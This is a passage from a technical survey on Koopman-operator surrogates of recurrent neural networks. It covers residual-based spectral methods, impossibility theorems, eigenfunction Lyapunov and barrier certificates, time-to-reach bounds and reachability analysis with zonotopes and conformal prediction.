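A residual also gives some information about where λ lies. The ε-pseudospectrum of 𝒦 consists of the numbers that can enter the spectrum when a perturbation of size less than ε is added to 𝒦, and the limits of those numbers. Colbrook, Ayton and Szőke (2022) state in *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* that, with unlimited data, every eigenvalue that passes the test lies in this set. If the system preserves its sampling distribution, λ is therefore at most ε from the spectrum.

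For other systems, the distance can be much larger. The matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9) has 0.9 as its only eigenvalue, yet some unit vector satisfies the eigenvalue equation for 1.1 with a residual of 0.008. Similarly, in a network with strong transient growth, a candidate above 1 may pass a strict test even though every true eigenvalue is below 1.

### Finding the eigenvalues that K misses

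Discarding bad candidates doesn't recover anything that K missed. For the tent map, the rule rejects the eigenvalue 0 and leaves nothing. A second algorithm in residual DMD therefore ignores the eigenvalues of K and tests a grid of complex numbers z. At each grid point, it finds the function in the dictionary's span with the smallest residual by solving

(L − zA\* − z̄A + |z|²G)v = μGv

for the smallest μ. The residual is √μ. The points where it falls below ε form an estimate of the pseudospectrum, and the vectors v give the corresponding approximate eigenfunctions.

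For the tent map with N cosines, the smallest residual can be computed by hand:

√(1 + |z|² − 2|z| cos(π/(N+1))).

| Cosines in the dictionary | Highest frequency j | Residual at z = 0 | Residual at \|z\| = 0.5 | Residual at \|z\| = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 512 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| 30 | about 537 million | 1 | 0.51 | 0.10 |

As N grows, the residual tends to zero on the unit circle and stays away from zero inside it. So the three matrices that gave only the eigenvalue 0 also contain the information about the circle. Extracting it requires increasingly dense sampling, because each extra cosine doubles the frequency that the samples have to resolve.

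With unlimited data, the computed residual at z is never smaller than the minimum over all observables, so the estimate contains no false points. As the dictionary grows and the grid becomes finer, the estimate converges to the set of all numbers that have approximate eigenfunctions with residual at most ε. Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko tested a related search on the Duffing oscillator, both with and without damping. EDMD produced spurious eigenvalues at every dictionary size they tried, while the search converged with the same data and dictionary.

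### Kernels and learned dictionaries

Kernel EDMD can fit every training pair exactly, so residuals computed on those pairs can all be zero and are then meaningless. To avoid this, Colbrook and colleagues run kernel EDMD on one set of data, keep the leading N eigenvectors as the dictionary, and compute G, A and L from a second set. With N fixed, the residuals converge to their true values as the second set grows. A trained network can generate new pairs for this set on demand.

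The same precaution applies to learned dictionaries. ResKoopNet trains its neural network to minimize the residuals, so it can also overfit its training pairs. The final residuals should be computed on states not used in training.

Boullé, Colbrook and Conradie (2025), in *Convergent Methods for Koopman Operators on Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, avoid sample averages altogether. They measure size in the kernel's own space of functions and study the adjoint of 𝒦, also called the Perron–Frobenius operator. The adjoint turns the kernel function centred on a state into the one centred on the next state:

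𝒦\*k(·, h) = k(·, F(h)).

All the products needed for the residual are then kernel values, and the third matrix has entries k(h′ᵢ, h′ⱼ). The residual is exact for any finite set of samples, regardless of their distribution. In a test on the chaotic Lorenz system, most of the kernel EDMD eigenvalues inside the unit circle were spurious.

However, a small residual for the adjoint does not guarantee that any observable behaves like an eigenfunction. The tent map is an example when size is measured by the root mean square. Its adjoint maps c₁ to zero because c₁ is uncorrelated with the next value of every observable. The number 0 therefore has an adjoint residual of 0, although no observable of the network decays to zero in one step.

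### What no algorithm can compute from trajectories

Residual DMD needs more data and larger dictionaries to find the whole spectrum, and the impossibility results concern how these two may grow. A method works in a single limit if it produces a sequence of answers, each computed from finitely many evaluations of F, that converges to the correct answer for every system in a given class. The dictionary and the data set may both grow along the sequence, by any fixed or adaptive rule. A method with two successive limits lets the data grow without bound for each fixed dictionary, and then enlarges the dictionary. In practice one always stops early, and a method with two limits gives no general rule for how much data each dictionary needs.

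Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko show that three successive limits are enough to compute the approximate point spectrum for general continuous systems, and that no method can do it with two. A single limit suffices if the system preserves its distribution and one knows how fast F can vary from state to state. Even under these conditions, no single-limit method can decide whether 𝒦 has an eigenvalue other than 1 for every smooth, invertible, volume-preserving map of a torus with known bounds on its derivatives. Randomness doesn't help, because no randomized method can converge to the right answer for every such map with probability above one half, which a coin flip already achieves. Two limits are enough to answer the question.

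For any given method, the proofs construct a system on which it fails. At any stage, the method has sampled F at only finitely many states, so one can alter F elsewhere in a way that changes the spectrum but none of the data. Once the method's output has adjusted to the altered system, one alters F again on a smaller region. These systems converge to one on which the method's output switches back and forth forever.

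Boullé and colleagues prove a similar result for some kernel spaces. No method can compute the approximate point spectrum of 𝒦 on these spaces in two successive limits, even with exact evaluations of F, and no randomized method can succeed with probability above 2/3. Three limits suffice. But the proof uses systems whose states are positive integers, not vectors of real numbers. Applying 𝒦 to an observable that is nonzero at a single state gives one that is nonzero at every state that F maps there, and finitely many forward steps can't identify all of those states. The theorem therefore doesn't establish this barrier for kernel spaces over the continuous hidden states of a recurrent network.

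### What the weights add

These results assume that a method can only evaluate F state by state. The weights of a trained network determine F everywhere, so the constructions, which alter F between the samples, no longer apply. The weights also give the bound on how fast F varies. For a plain tanh network, the states that follow h and z are at most ‖W‖ × ‖h − z‖ apart.

With such a bound, Colbrook, Mezić and Stepanenko can compute, in a single limit, the set of numbers that have approximate eigenfunctions with residual at most ε. Every number their method returns is guaranteed to be in this set. The method does not require the network to preserve a distribution, which matters because a network with stable memories contracts the states around them. The theorem's assumptions hold for a tanh network with an invertible matrix W and states distributed uniformly on a box. Computing the spectrum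 itself requires a second limit, in which ε goes to zero.

However, the method is impractical for large networks because its guarantee relies on samples that cover the whole state space. A 256-unit network would need more samples than anyone could compute. Knowing the weights also does not make every long-run question answerable, since reachability is undecidable for small ReLU networks.

The impossibility theorems rule out methods that work for every system in a class, so they imply nothing about one particular network. An analyst may be able to find the spectrum of a single well-behaved system directly, as with the tent map. A network that converges to one stable fixed point can be even easier, because the Jacobian at that point determines the eigenvalues on a suitable space of functions.

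### The spectrum depends on the function space

The Koopman operator turns one function into another, and its eigenvalues depend on which functions one allows. For h → tanh(2h), each of four reasonable choices of allowed functions gives a different set of eigenvalues.

| Allowed observables | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|
| Finite mean square over uniform states on [−1, 1] | Every complex number with absolute value below 2.45 |
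| Continuous functions on [−1, 1] | 1 and every complex number with absolute value below 1 |
| Analytic functions on a small disk around 0.9575 | 1, 0.166, 0.028, 0.005, … |
| Functions on the two settled states | 1 |

The first row follows from constructing an observable φ. The network never moves a state in [−1, 1] above tanh(2) ≈ 0.964, so φ can take any values between 0.964 and 1. The rule φ(F(h)) = λφ(h) extends φ to the states that follow, and φ is zero at 0.9575 and below. Near 0.9575, each step multiplies φ² by |λ|² and the length of the corresponding interval by about 0.166. The mean square is therefore finite whenever 0.166|λ|² is below 1, or |λ| is below 2.45. If φ must also be continuous, it has to tend to zero at 0.9575, so |λ| must be below 1, apart from the eigenvalue 1 of the constant function.

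In the third row, the eigenvalues are the powers of the slope at the fixed point, as one would expect from the linearization. Colbrook and colleagues point out that the Koopman operator can be compact on such a space of analytic functions, in which case the eigenvalues of finite matrices converge much more reliably.

On the space in the first row, the fitted values 1.23 and 0.97 ± 0.30i are all true eigenvalues of 𝒦, so they are not spurious in the strict sense. But the surrogates pair them with poor eigenfunctions, whose residuals are 0.23 and 0.29. The analyst therefore needs the eigenfunction's residual, in a stated norm, as well as evidence that the number lies in the spectrum.

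When size is measured by the root mean square, the sampling distribution determines the function space. If all the samples are moved to the settled states, the last row of the table applies instead of the first, even though the network hasn't changed. Likewise, the sentiment network's printed eigenvalue of 0.9999 is relative to the distribution of states produced by 64 padded reviews.

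## Do spectral properties of the surrogate prove stability or safety of the network?

The surrogate's eigenvalues alone do not prove that the network is stable or safe. For the one-neuron network h → tanh(2h), every Koopman eigenvalue with a continuous eigenfunction has absolute value at most 1, yet the network has an unstable fixed point at 0 and two stable fixed points that act as memories. Fitted eigenvalues are no more reliable. A linear fit to the same network gives K ≈ 1.23, which predicts unlimited growth even though the network's state never leaves [−1, 1]. A proof also needs the eigenfunctions, because they connect each eigenvalue to particular states.

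### What exact eigenfunctions prove

A Lyapunov function decreases along every trajectory until the trajectory reaches the attractor. If an eigenfunction φ has an eigenvalue λ with |λ| below 1, then |φ| is nearly a Lyapunov function, because each step multiplies it by |λ|.

Mauroy and Mezić (2014), in *Global stability analysis using the eigenfunctions of the Koopman operator*, base a stability theorem on this fact. They work in continuous time, but the argument carries over to a network. Take a closed, bounded region that the network never leaves, and a continuous eigenfunction on it with |λ| below 1. Every trajectory in the region then converges to the set where φ is zero. With several such eigenfunctions, trajectories converge to the states where all of them are zero. If those states are exactly the attractor, the attractor is stable and attracts the whole region, and

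V(h) = |φ₁(h)| + … + |φₖ(h)|

is a Lyapunov function. Each step multiplies it by at most the largest |λ|.

Proving that a network converges to a fixed point can take more than one eigenfunction. Consider a two-variable system that updates x₁ to 0.9x₁ and x₂ to 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁² at each step. The eigenfunction x₁ proves only that trajectories approach the line x₁ = 0. Adding x₁² doesn't help, because it is zero on the same line. Adding x₂ − x₁² does help, because the origin is the only point where both it and x₁ are zero. The sum V = |x₁| + |x₂ − x₁²| then falls by at least 10% per step, so every trajectory converges to the origin. Mauroy and Mezić exclude redundant products such as x₁² by requiring a nonzero gradient at the fixed point. A network with 256 units typically needs 256 eigenfunctions for a fixed point and 255 for a line of fixed points.

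Mauroy and Mezić also prove a converse. If the Jacobian at a fixed point has distinct, stable eigenvalues and the point attracts the whole region, then a full set of smooth Koopman eigenfunctions exists on that region, with the same eigenvalues as the Jacobian. Only the existence of these eigenfunctions over the whole region adds information to the linearization, which already gives the eigenvalues.

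In the one-neuron network, every continuous eigenfunction on [−1, 1] that decays is zero from −0.9575 to 0.9575, so it cannot single out either memory. This happens for the same reason that an exact finite dictionary cannot tell the two memories apart. A stability proof for one memory can therefore only cover states inside that memory's basin.

### Invariant sets and barriers

An eigenfunction with eigenvalue 1 never changes along a trajectory, so the network can never leave a set such as {φ ≥ c}. The indicator function of a basin is one example. Mauroy and Mezić obtain others by multiplying powers of eigenfunctions so that the eigenvalues cancel. In the two-variable system, 0.9 raised to the power 6.58 is 0.5, so the ratio

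(x₂ − x₁²) / |x₁|^6.58

stays constant along every trajectory with x₁ ≠ 0. The curves on which the ratio has a fixed value divide the plane into strips that no trajectory crosses.

Safety proofs use such curves as barriers. A barrier function has a level that trajectories cannot cross, with all the initial states on one side and all the forbidden states on the other. A decaying eigenfunction φ can serve as one if |φ| is at most c at every initial state and above c at every forbidden state. The network then never reaches a forbidden state. The sign of a real eigenfunction can also be a barrier, since it never changes along a trajectory when λ is positive. The growing eigenfunctions that Dabholkar and Barak learned are therefore barriers between basins, provided they are exact.

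### When the eigenfunction is only approximate

Now suppose that the eigenvalue equation holds only to within ε at every state of a region that the network never leaves:

|φ(F(h)) − λφ(h)| ≤ ε.

Each step then multiplies |φ| by at most |λ| and adds at most ε. After t steps,

|φ(h(t))| ≤ |λ|ᵗ|φ(h(0))| + ε(1 − |λ|ᵗ)/(1 − |λ|).

The first term decays to zero, so |φ| eventually falls below any level above ε/(1 − |λ|). The proof now shows convergence only to a band around the zeros of φ. The table gives the width of that band for ε = 0.01, and the ε needed to reduce it to 0.1. The last three eigenvalues in the table are the absolute values of those Naiman and Azencot found for their sentiment network.

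| \|λ\| | Final bound on \|φ\| for ε = 0.01 | ε needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.9942 | 1.7 | 0.0006 |
| 0.9965 | 2.9 | 0.00035 |
| 0.9999 | 100 | 0.00001 |

If φ is scaled to a maximum absolute value of 1, a bound of 1 or more is useless, so the slow modes that carry memory are the hardest to certify.

Proving that a memory lasts is just as hard. With |λ| = 0.9999, the memory horizon is about 46,000 steps. But if φ starts at 1 and the residual can subtract up to 0.01 per step, the error could cancel φ after about 100 steps, so the memory is guaranteed for only about 100 of the 46,000 steps. With λ = 1, errors of up to ε per step can accumulate without limit. If φ differs by at least 1 between the initial and forbidden states, safety is guaranteed only while fewer than 1/ε steps have passed.

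The state may also be far from the attractor even when the eigenfunction φ is small. Mauroy and Mezić give the example dx/dt = −x³, whose linearization at zero cannot determine stability. The eigenfunction φ(x) = exp(−1/(2x²)) decays along trajectories and is zero only at x = 0, which proves that every trajectory converges there. But φ is so flat near zero that |φ| ≤ 0.01 allows any |x| up to 0.33. A Taylor expansion around the fixed point misses φ entirely because all its derivatives vanish there.

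Bierwart and Mauroy (2026), in *Error bounds on analytic Koopman-based Lyapunov functions*, derive a continuous-time version of the bound. They approximate the eigenfunctions at a stable fixed point by Taylor polynomials and add the squares to get a candidate Lyapunov function. Suppose that the candidate is within ε₁ of the exact function throughout a region, and its rate of change is within ε₂. Trajectories that start inside a suitable level set then provably reach the states where the candidate is at most

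ε₁ + ε₂/(2|Re λ|),

where λ is the slowest eigenvalue. Here too, the error is divided by a decay rate. On a box half as wide as the one where the eigenfunctions are analytic, each additional degree halves their main bound on the error in an eigenfunction. But the error bounds require a limit on the eigenfunction itself or on its infinitely many remaining Taylor coefficients. Bierwart and Mauroy estimate the size of the analytic box from finitely many coefficients, which is weaker than a proof.

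### A stable surrogate of a network with two memories

The bound ε/(1 − |λ|) needs the largest residual, and a mean-square residual cannot replace it. The one-neuron surrogate fitted to states in [0.5, 1] shows why:

next h ≈ 0.60 + 0.39h.

The surrogate's eigenvalue 0.39 has the eigenfunction φ(h) = h − 0.98, which is zero only at 0.98. If this eigenpair were exact, every trajectory would converge to 0.98. In the network, however, all negative states converge to −0.9575, even though the root-mean-square residual is only about 0.013.

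Sampling a few negative states would hardly change the root-mean-square residual. If one state in 10,000 came from [−1, 0], it would still be below 0.02, although the residual at a typical negative state is about 1. The uniform bound avoids this problem because it depends on the largest residual. On [0.5, 1], it correctly places the settled state within about 0.056 of 0.98. On [−1, 1], the largest residual is 1.21 and the bound is 1.99. The other memory is 1.94 away from 0.98, so the bound correctly includes it as a possible settled state.

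Residual DMD has the same limitation, because its residuals are averages over samples.

### Bounds on when a target can be reached

Eigenfunctions can also rule out a forbidden region by timing. If an eigenfunction decays at a known rate, its values at two states determine how long the trip between them must take. For a network, the number of steps from h(0) to h(t) is

t = ln(|φ(h(t))| / |φ(h(0))|) / ln |λ|.

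*Time-to-reach Bounds for Verification of Dynamical Systems Using the Koopman Spectrum* (Ding and Deka, 2024) applies the continuous-time version of this formula to sets of states. For each eigenfunction φ, the smallest and largest values of |φ| on the initial set and on the target set give an interval of possible arrival times. Any arrival time must lie in all of these intervals, so if they have no time in common, the target can never be reached. If they do overlap, the target may still be unreachable.

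Their simplest example has two coordinates that both decay at rate 1. Both start between 6 and 7. In the target set, the first coordinate lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 4 and 5. The first coordinate has to shrink by a factor between 3 and 7, which takes 1.10 to 1.95 time units. The second has to shrink by a factor between 1.2 and 1.75, which takes 0.18 to 0.56 time units. These intervals do not overlap, so no trajectory reaches the target. If the first coordinate starts between 3 and 4 instead, its interval is 0.41 to 1.39, which overlaps the second coordinate's interval, and in this case the target is reachable.

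Complex eigenfunctions also have an angle, which advances at a constant rate and gives repeating time windows. In a linear spiral, the absolute values alone gave arrival times between 0.898 and 1.383, and adding the angles narrowed the range to between 0.928 and 1.339.

Products of eigenfunctions are also eigenfunctions, and Ding and Deka search over them by linear programming. To make the search tractable, they replace the exact range of a product with the range implied by its factors. For absolute values, the search then gives the same answer as intersecting the factors' intervals directly, because a product's inequality is a weighted sum of its factors' inequalities and holds at any time when they all hold.

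The method assumes a fixed point where no eigenvalue of the linearization has real part zero. Neither set may contain the fixed point or part of a limit cycle, and the eigenfunctions must stay away from zero on both sets. Ding and Deka tested systems with 2 to 16 state variables:

| System | State variables | Question | Computed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duffing oscillator | 2 | When can it enter either of two separate boxes? | 0.815 to 1.443, and 5.009 to 5.934 |
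| Cart with a pole, under a controller | 4 | Can the pole hit a wall at 1.3? | Possible from 0.157 to 0.955 |
| The same cart | 4 | Can the pole hit a wall at 1.7? | No common time |
| Eight agents moving to a common point | 16 | Can they enter either of two unsafe sets? | No common time |

Simulations agreed with these results. The method did not need to carry any set forward in time. For the 16-variable system in the obstacle test, it took 59 seconds to compute the eigenfunctions and 0.03 seconds to compute the time bounds from them.

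However, the theorem requires exact eigenfunctions, and in every row of the table Ding and Deka computed them numerically without bounding the error. "No common time" is therefore strong evidence of safety in these tests, but not a proof. The error matters most for slow modes. A 1% error in a value of φ shifts the arrival time by about a tenth of a step for λ = 0.9 and by about 100 steps for λ = 0.9999.

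### The version that accounts for errors

The method in *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty* (Ding and Deka, 2025) adds two sources of error. It learns the eigenfunctions from trajectories with residual DMD and estimates the extreme values of each eigenfunction from random samples of the two sets.

Sampling errs in the unsafe direction. The largest sampled value can never exceed the true maximum, and the smallest can never fall below the true minimum, so the computed time intervals are too narrow and may fail to overlap when the true ones do. The main theorem bounds this effect. With probability at least 1 − δ, the endpoints are off by at most

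(sampling tolerance + eigenfunction error) / (slowest rate),

where the slowest rate is the smallest |Re λ| for bounds from absolute values and the smallest |Im λ| for bounds from angles. Widening every interval by this amount would restore a probabilistic guarantee if the theorem's assumptions hold.

Those assumptions are demanding. The theorem assumes a bound on the eigenfunction error, defined as the largest relative error anywhere on the sets. It also requires knowing how fast the learned eigenfunctions vary, which Ding and Deka estimated from samples in their experiments and multiplied by a safety factor. They leave errors in the eigenvalues to future work, though these can be large for slow modes. For an eigenvalue printed as 0.9999, rounding alone can change every computed time by a factor of up to three.

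The required number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Halving the tolerance doubles the required number for each variable, so a two-variable system needs 4 times as many samples and a ten-variable system needs over 1,000 times as many.

The tests used two or three state variables. In a system with known eigenfunctions and in the Duffing oscillator, the actual endpoint error stayed below the theoretical bound in all 1,000 trials of every setting. For the Duffing oscillator, the reference interval was 3.57 to 4.15. Polynomials of degree 8 sometimes gave better time bounds than those of degree 10 to 14. Ding and Deka attribute this to residual DMD, which controls the average error along trajectories, whereas the time bounds depend on the worst error at a single state.

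The third test was whether the chaotic Rössler system could move from one box to another within one time unit. A competing method lifted the three variables to 73 observables and propagated a whole set of states. That set was so large that it overlapped the target, so the result was inconclusive. The time intervals did not overlap, and simulations confirmed that the system did not reach the target.

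### The surrogate proposes and a verifier checks

The methods so far try to transfer a property from the surrogate to the network, so they need a bound on the difference between the two. One can avoid this bound by using the surrogate only to find a candidate Lyapunov or barrier function, which a verifier then checks against the network's own update map F.

For stability, let R be a region and V the candidate function, with numbers c and m > 0. The verifier has to prove that for every state h in R,

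F(h) is in R, and V(F(h)) ≤ max(c, V(h) − m).

While V is above c, each step either lowers it by at least m or brings it to c or below. Once V is at most c, it stays there. Every trajectory that starts in R therefore enters the set {V ≤ c} within (V(h(0)) − c)/m steps, rounded up, and never leaves.

For safety, the candidate B must be at most 0 at every initial state and above 0 at every forbidden state. The initial states must lie in R, and the verifier has to prove that for every h in R with B(h) ≤ 0,

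F(h) is in R, and B(F(h)) ≤ 0.

By induction, no trajectory from an initial state reaches a forbidden one. The condition that F(h) stays in R matters more for networks than for continuous-time systems, because a network's state can jump over the edge of a region in one step, whereas a continuous trajectory has to cross the edge to leave.

Neither K nor λ appears in these conditions. A function derived from a poor surrogate may fail the check, and the analyst then has to try again. A sound verifier never accepts a false inequality, so errors in the surrogate cannot lead to a false certificate. A failed check does not show that the network is unsafe, because the candidate may violate a condition at some state or the verifier's bounds may be too loose.

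The surrogate 0.60 + 0.39h gives the candidate V(h) = |h − 0.98|. With c = 0.05 and m = 0.02, the stability condition holds on [0.5, 1] and even on [0.1, 1]. At h = 0.1, the surrogate predicts 0.64 while the network moves to 0.20, an error of 0.44, but the check still passes because it only requires the network to move towards 0.98. The certificate proves that every state in [0.1, 1] reaches [0.93, 1] within 42 steps and stays there. The bound ε/(1 − |λ|) on the same region is 0.72, which allows states as low as 0.26. On [−1, 1], the check correctly fails because the network moves from −0.5 to −0.76, which raises V from 1.48 to 1.74.

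The same approach works with inputs if the inequality holds for every allowed input. One example is B(h) = 0.71 − h for the neuron h → tanh(2h + x), with inputs between −0.53 and 0.53. If h is at least 0.71, the next state is at least tanh(0.89) ≈ 0.711, which proves that the neuron keeps its positive bit for an input sequence of any length. In a larger network, an approximate eigenfunction with eigenvalue near 1 could provide a candidate for B.

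The check also covers only a single step, and induction extends the result to unlimited time. Verifiers that follow a recurrent network through time produce looser bounds with every step. If the candidate V is a neural network, then for many architectures V(F(h)) is the output of one feedforward network, the kind of function that existing verifiers handle. The check is still difficult because the inequality has to hold throughout a region that may have hundreds of dimensions.

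### How far the checks have been carried out

Giesl, Hafstein and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel Methods for the Construction of Certified Lyapunov Functions via Approximate Koopman Eigenfunctions*, carry out both halves for a two-variable polynomial system. They take the linear part of each eigenfunction from the Jacobian at the fixed point. They compute the nonlinear part with a kernel method that makes the eigenvalue equation hold at 3,600 chosen states. The candidate Lyapunov function is a quadratic combination of the eigenfunctions.

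To check the candidate, they divide the square [−2, 2]² into 23,328 triangles and replace the candidate with a function that is linear on each triangle. They then test whether this function decreases along the true dynamics at every corner. An added margin, computed from the system's second derivatives, extends the result from the corners to the whole triangle. The test succeeded everywhere except in a very small area around the fixed point, where they recommend a separate Lyapunov function based on the linearization.

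Giesl and colleagues also prove an error bound for the approximate eigenfunctions. Its constants depend on the exact eigenfunctions, which are unknown, but the certificate does not require them. Checking a given candidate was orders of magnitude faster than searching for a Lyapunov function by linear programming. The method is limited to real eigenvalues and known dynamics, and it requires a grid. At the 109 points per coordinate they used, a ten-dimensional grid would have about 2 × 10²⁰ points.

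Neural-network verifiers avoid an explicit grid. Berin-Costain, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural KKL Observers*, use one called α,β-CROWN to bound the residual of a learned lifting at every state of a region. Their lifting belongs to an observer, a system that estimates a hidden state from measurements. They train a neural network to lift two state variables to five coordinates that should follow a linear rule driven by the measurements. The final error of the estimate is at most

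L × (largest residual)/(slowest decay rate) + (largest reconstruction error),

where L limits how much the map back to the original state can magnify an error. The verifier supplies bounds on L and on both errors. To reduce the largest residual, the training repeatedly searches for the states where the residual is worst and fits those again.

This bound has the same form as ε/(1 − |λ|), but with a certified ε. Berin-Costain and colleagues could choose the linear rule and gave it decay rates of at least 1 or 2, so slow modes never arose. An analyst cannot choose the slow modes of a trained network, and these modes are often the reason for studying it.

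None of these works certifies a trained recurrent network. Giesl et al. and Berin-Costain et al. tested oscillators and other two-variable systems, and both papers by Ding and Deka used simulated physical or mathematical systems. Dabholkar and Barak come closest, because they learned an eigenfunction for a trained 64-unit network. That eigenfunction is a natural candidate for a barrier, but they compared it only with simulated trajectories and did not verify an inequality over a region.

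## Can reachable sets of the surrogate bound what the network does?

An analyst can also follow a whole set of starting states through the surrogate and check at each step whether the set touches a forbidden region. This takes little computation when the surrogate is a matrix, even with thousands of observables. But the resulting sets bound what the network does only if they allow for the surrogate's error.

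### Why linear reachability is cheap

A box in 256 dimensions has 2²⁵⁶ corners, far too many to multiply by a matrix one at a time. Verifiers avoid corners by storing the box as a zonotope, which consists of a centre c and a list of vectors g₁ to g_p called generators. It contains every point

c + β₁g₁ + … + β_p g_p, with each β between −1 and 1.

The 256-dimensional box needs only 256 generators. Three operations on zonotopes are exact. Multiplying the centre and each generator by a matrix applies that matrix to the whole zonotope. Adding the centres of two zonotopes and joining their lists of generators gives their sum, which is the set of all points formed by adding a point of one to a point of the other. The largest value of a linear expression q·x over a zonotope with centre c and generators gᵢ is q·c plus the sum of all |q·gᵢ|.

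Much larger systems become tractable when the question involves only a few directions. Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018), in *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, study linear differential equations. With a million variables, the matrix that maps the initial state to a later one has 10¹² entries and fills 8 TB. But when the forbidden region depends on just a few linear expressions of the state and the initial set varies in just a few directions, they need only the small matrix that connects the two. Computing it takes as many simulations as there are expressions or directions, whichever is fewer. At each time step, a linear program either proves that no initial state reaches the forbidden region or returns one that does.

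This worked with a billion variables for a sparse model of heat diffusion. Bak (2018), in *Numerical Verification of 10000-dimensional Linear Systems 10000x Faster*, used the improved algorithm to verify a system with 10,922 variables about 10,000 times faster than the year before, when it had taken up to 24 hours. These programs use ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so they are not strictly sound.

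A fitted K is usually dense, so methods for sparse matrices don't help, but the trick of using only a few directions still works. If a network's output score is a weighted sum of observables with weights c, the surrogate's score after t steps is Ψ(h(0))Kᵗc. One can compute Kc, K²c and so on with one matrix-vector product per step, without forming Kᵗ. For 256 units and a dictionary up to degree two, each product takes 1.1 billion multiplications, so a thousand steps take about 10¹². Storing the matrix, which takes 8.8 GB, is harder.

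### The lifted initial set is curved

Lifting causes a difficulty that ordinary linear systems don't have. In the earlier example, x₁ updates to 0.9x₁ and x₂ to 0.5x₂ + 0.31x₁², and the dictionary x₁, x₂, x₁² is exact. If x₁ starts anywhere between −1 and 1 and x₂ starts at 0, the lifted states (x₁, 0, x₁²) form a piece of a parabola, which no zonotope can match exactly. The smallest box around it allows x₁ from −1 to 1 and, independently, x₁² from 0 to 1, so it contains (0, 0, 1), which no state lifts to.

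Such points cause false alarms. Let the forbidden region be |x₁| ≤ 0.3 and x₂ ≥ 0.1. After one step, the point (0, 0, 1) moves to x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 0.31, which is forbidden. The real states with |x₁| ≤ 0.3 have x₂ ≤ 0.034, so the system is safe at this step, but we can't prove this using the box.

If the initial interval is split into four equal pieces, none of them touches the forbidden region, because the two inner pieces give x₂ of at most 0.078 and the two outer ones give |x₁| of at least 0.45. But with 256 uncertain coordinates, halving each one produces 2²⁵⁶ pieces. A dictionary that contains only the constant and the coordinates makes this splitting unnecessary, because it lifts a box to a box, but it usually gives a less accurate surrogate.

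### Algorithms for curved initial sets

Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems after Koopman Operator Linearization*, gave the first reachability algorithm for linear dynamics with a curved initial set. For each time step, it does the following:

1. Enclose the lifted initial set in a box, using interval arithmetic.
2. Carry the forbidden region backwards through the matrix to the starting time.
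3. Discard the initial states that lie outside it, compute a new box for the rest, and repeat while the set keeps shrinking.
4. If some states remain, split the set and try again.
5. After a fixed number of splits, pass what is left to dReal, a solver that handles the nonlinear constraints directly.

In the parabola example, steps 2 and 3 are enough. To reach the forbidden region, a lifted state must start with |x₁| ≤ 0.333 and an x₁² entry of at least 0.323. But the first condition limits x₁² to at most 0.111, so no initial state satisfies both.

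They tested the algorithm on four systems, using surrogates fitted to simulated trajectories. The table gives running times in seconds across three positions of the forbidden region for each system. Flow\* is an established tool that works on the original equations.

| System | State variables | Observables | Flow\*, original equations | dReal alone, surrogate | Splitting, surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
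| Coupled Van der Pol oscillators | 4 | 131 | 251–1,665 | 557–788 | 0.6–54 |
| Biological model | 7 | 104 | 239–261 | 426–471 | 0.6–179 |
| Steam governor | 3 | 71 | 61–285 | 29–197 | 19–183 |
| Rössler system | 3 | 70 | 55–78 | 175–181 | 3.5–9.5 |

When the forbidden region was far away, splitting took under a second for the oscillators and the biological model, and for the biological model it finished without any calls to dReal.

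Here, "safe" means that the surrogate avoids the forbidden region at the times checked. Bak and colleagues measured the surrogates' errors only on simulations from the corners and centre of each initial set. In the Rössler system, the error reached 0.4, while neighbouring test cases moved the boundary of the forbidden region by just 0.025, so the surrogate's verdict could easily be wrong for the true system in cases that close. The results for the biological model were more convincing, with errors below 0.0012 and boundary steps of 0.002. Bak and colleagues do not expect guaranteed error bounds for systems known only through data, though statistical bounds may be possible.

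In follow-up work, Bak, Bogomolov and colleagues, in *Reachability of Koopman linearized systems using explicit kernel approximation*, address both the choice of observables and the curved initial set. Their observables, called random Fourier features, have the form

√2 cos(ω·h + b),

with a random vector ω and a random angle b. The dot products of these features approximate a Gaussian kernel, so a finite list of them can stand in for the kernel's implicit dictionary. On the same four systems, the new observables were more accurate for the steam governor and the Rössler system. For the other two, the older dictionary was better at first, but its error exploded over longer times.

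They represent the initial set with polynomial zonotopes, in which the coefficients can be multiplied together or raised to powers. The parabola above is exactly the set of points α(1, 0, 0) + α²(0, 0, 1) with α between −1 and 1, and a matrix maps it exactly to another polynomial zonotope. For cosines, a Taylor expansion with a guaranteed remainder gives a close enclosure. The algorithm splits these sets only when a simpler enclosure touches the forbidden region. It no longer needs dReal and was the fastest method in every test, often by orders of magnitude, but its guarantee still covers only the surrogate.

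### Inflating the sets by a measured error

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns errors on past runs into a bound for a new run. *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* uses it to make reachable sets cover the true system. One neural network lifts the state, a matrix advances it, and a second network maps it back. Since every step in between is linear, a neural-network verifier has to bound only these two networks, however long the run is. The analyst then enlarges the resulting sets:

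1. Run the true system and the surrogate together from M random starts.
2. Divide the error in each coordinate at each step by the largest error seen there in a separate batch of runs. The largest of these ratios is the run's score.
3. Sort the scores from small to large. For a failure probability δ, let C be the score at position (M + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.
4. Enlarge the set at each step, in each coordinate, by C times the error used as the divisor there.

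For a new random run, the enlarged sets contain the whole true trajectory with probability at least 1 − δ. The experiments used simulated robots with reference-tracking controllers and 100 calibration runs per system.

| System | State variables | Steps | Guaranteed coverage | Observed coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.3 s |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 0.4 s |
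| 3D quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% | 0.7 s |
| Hopper | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% | 11.0 s |
| Swimmer | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 21.4 s |

With M = 100 and δ = 1%, step 3 selects the 100th of the 100 scores, so the 99% guarantee depends on the largest error in 100 runs. A 99.9% guarantee needs at least 999 runs.

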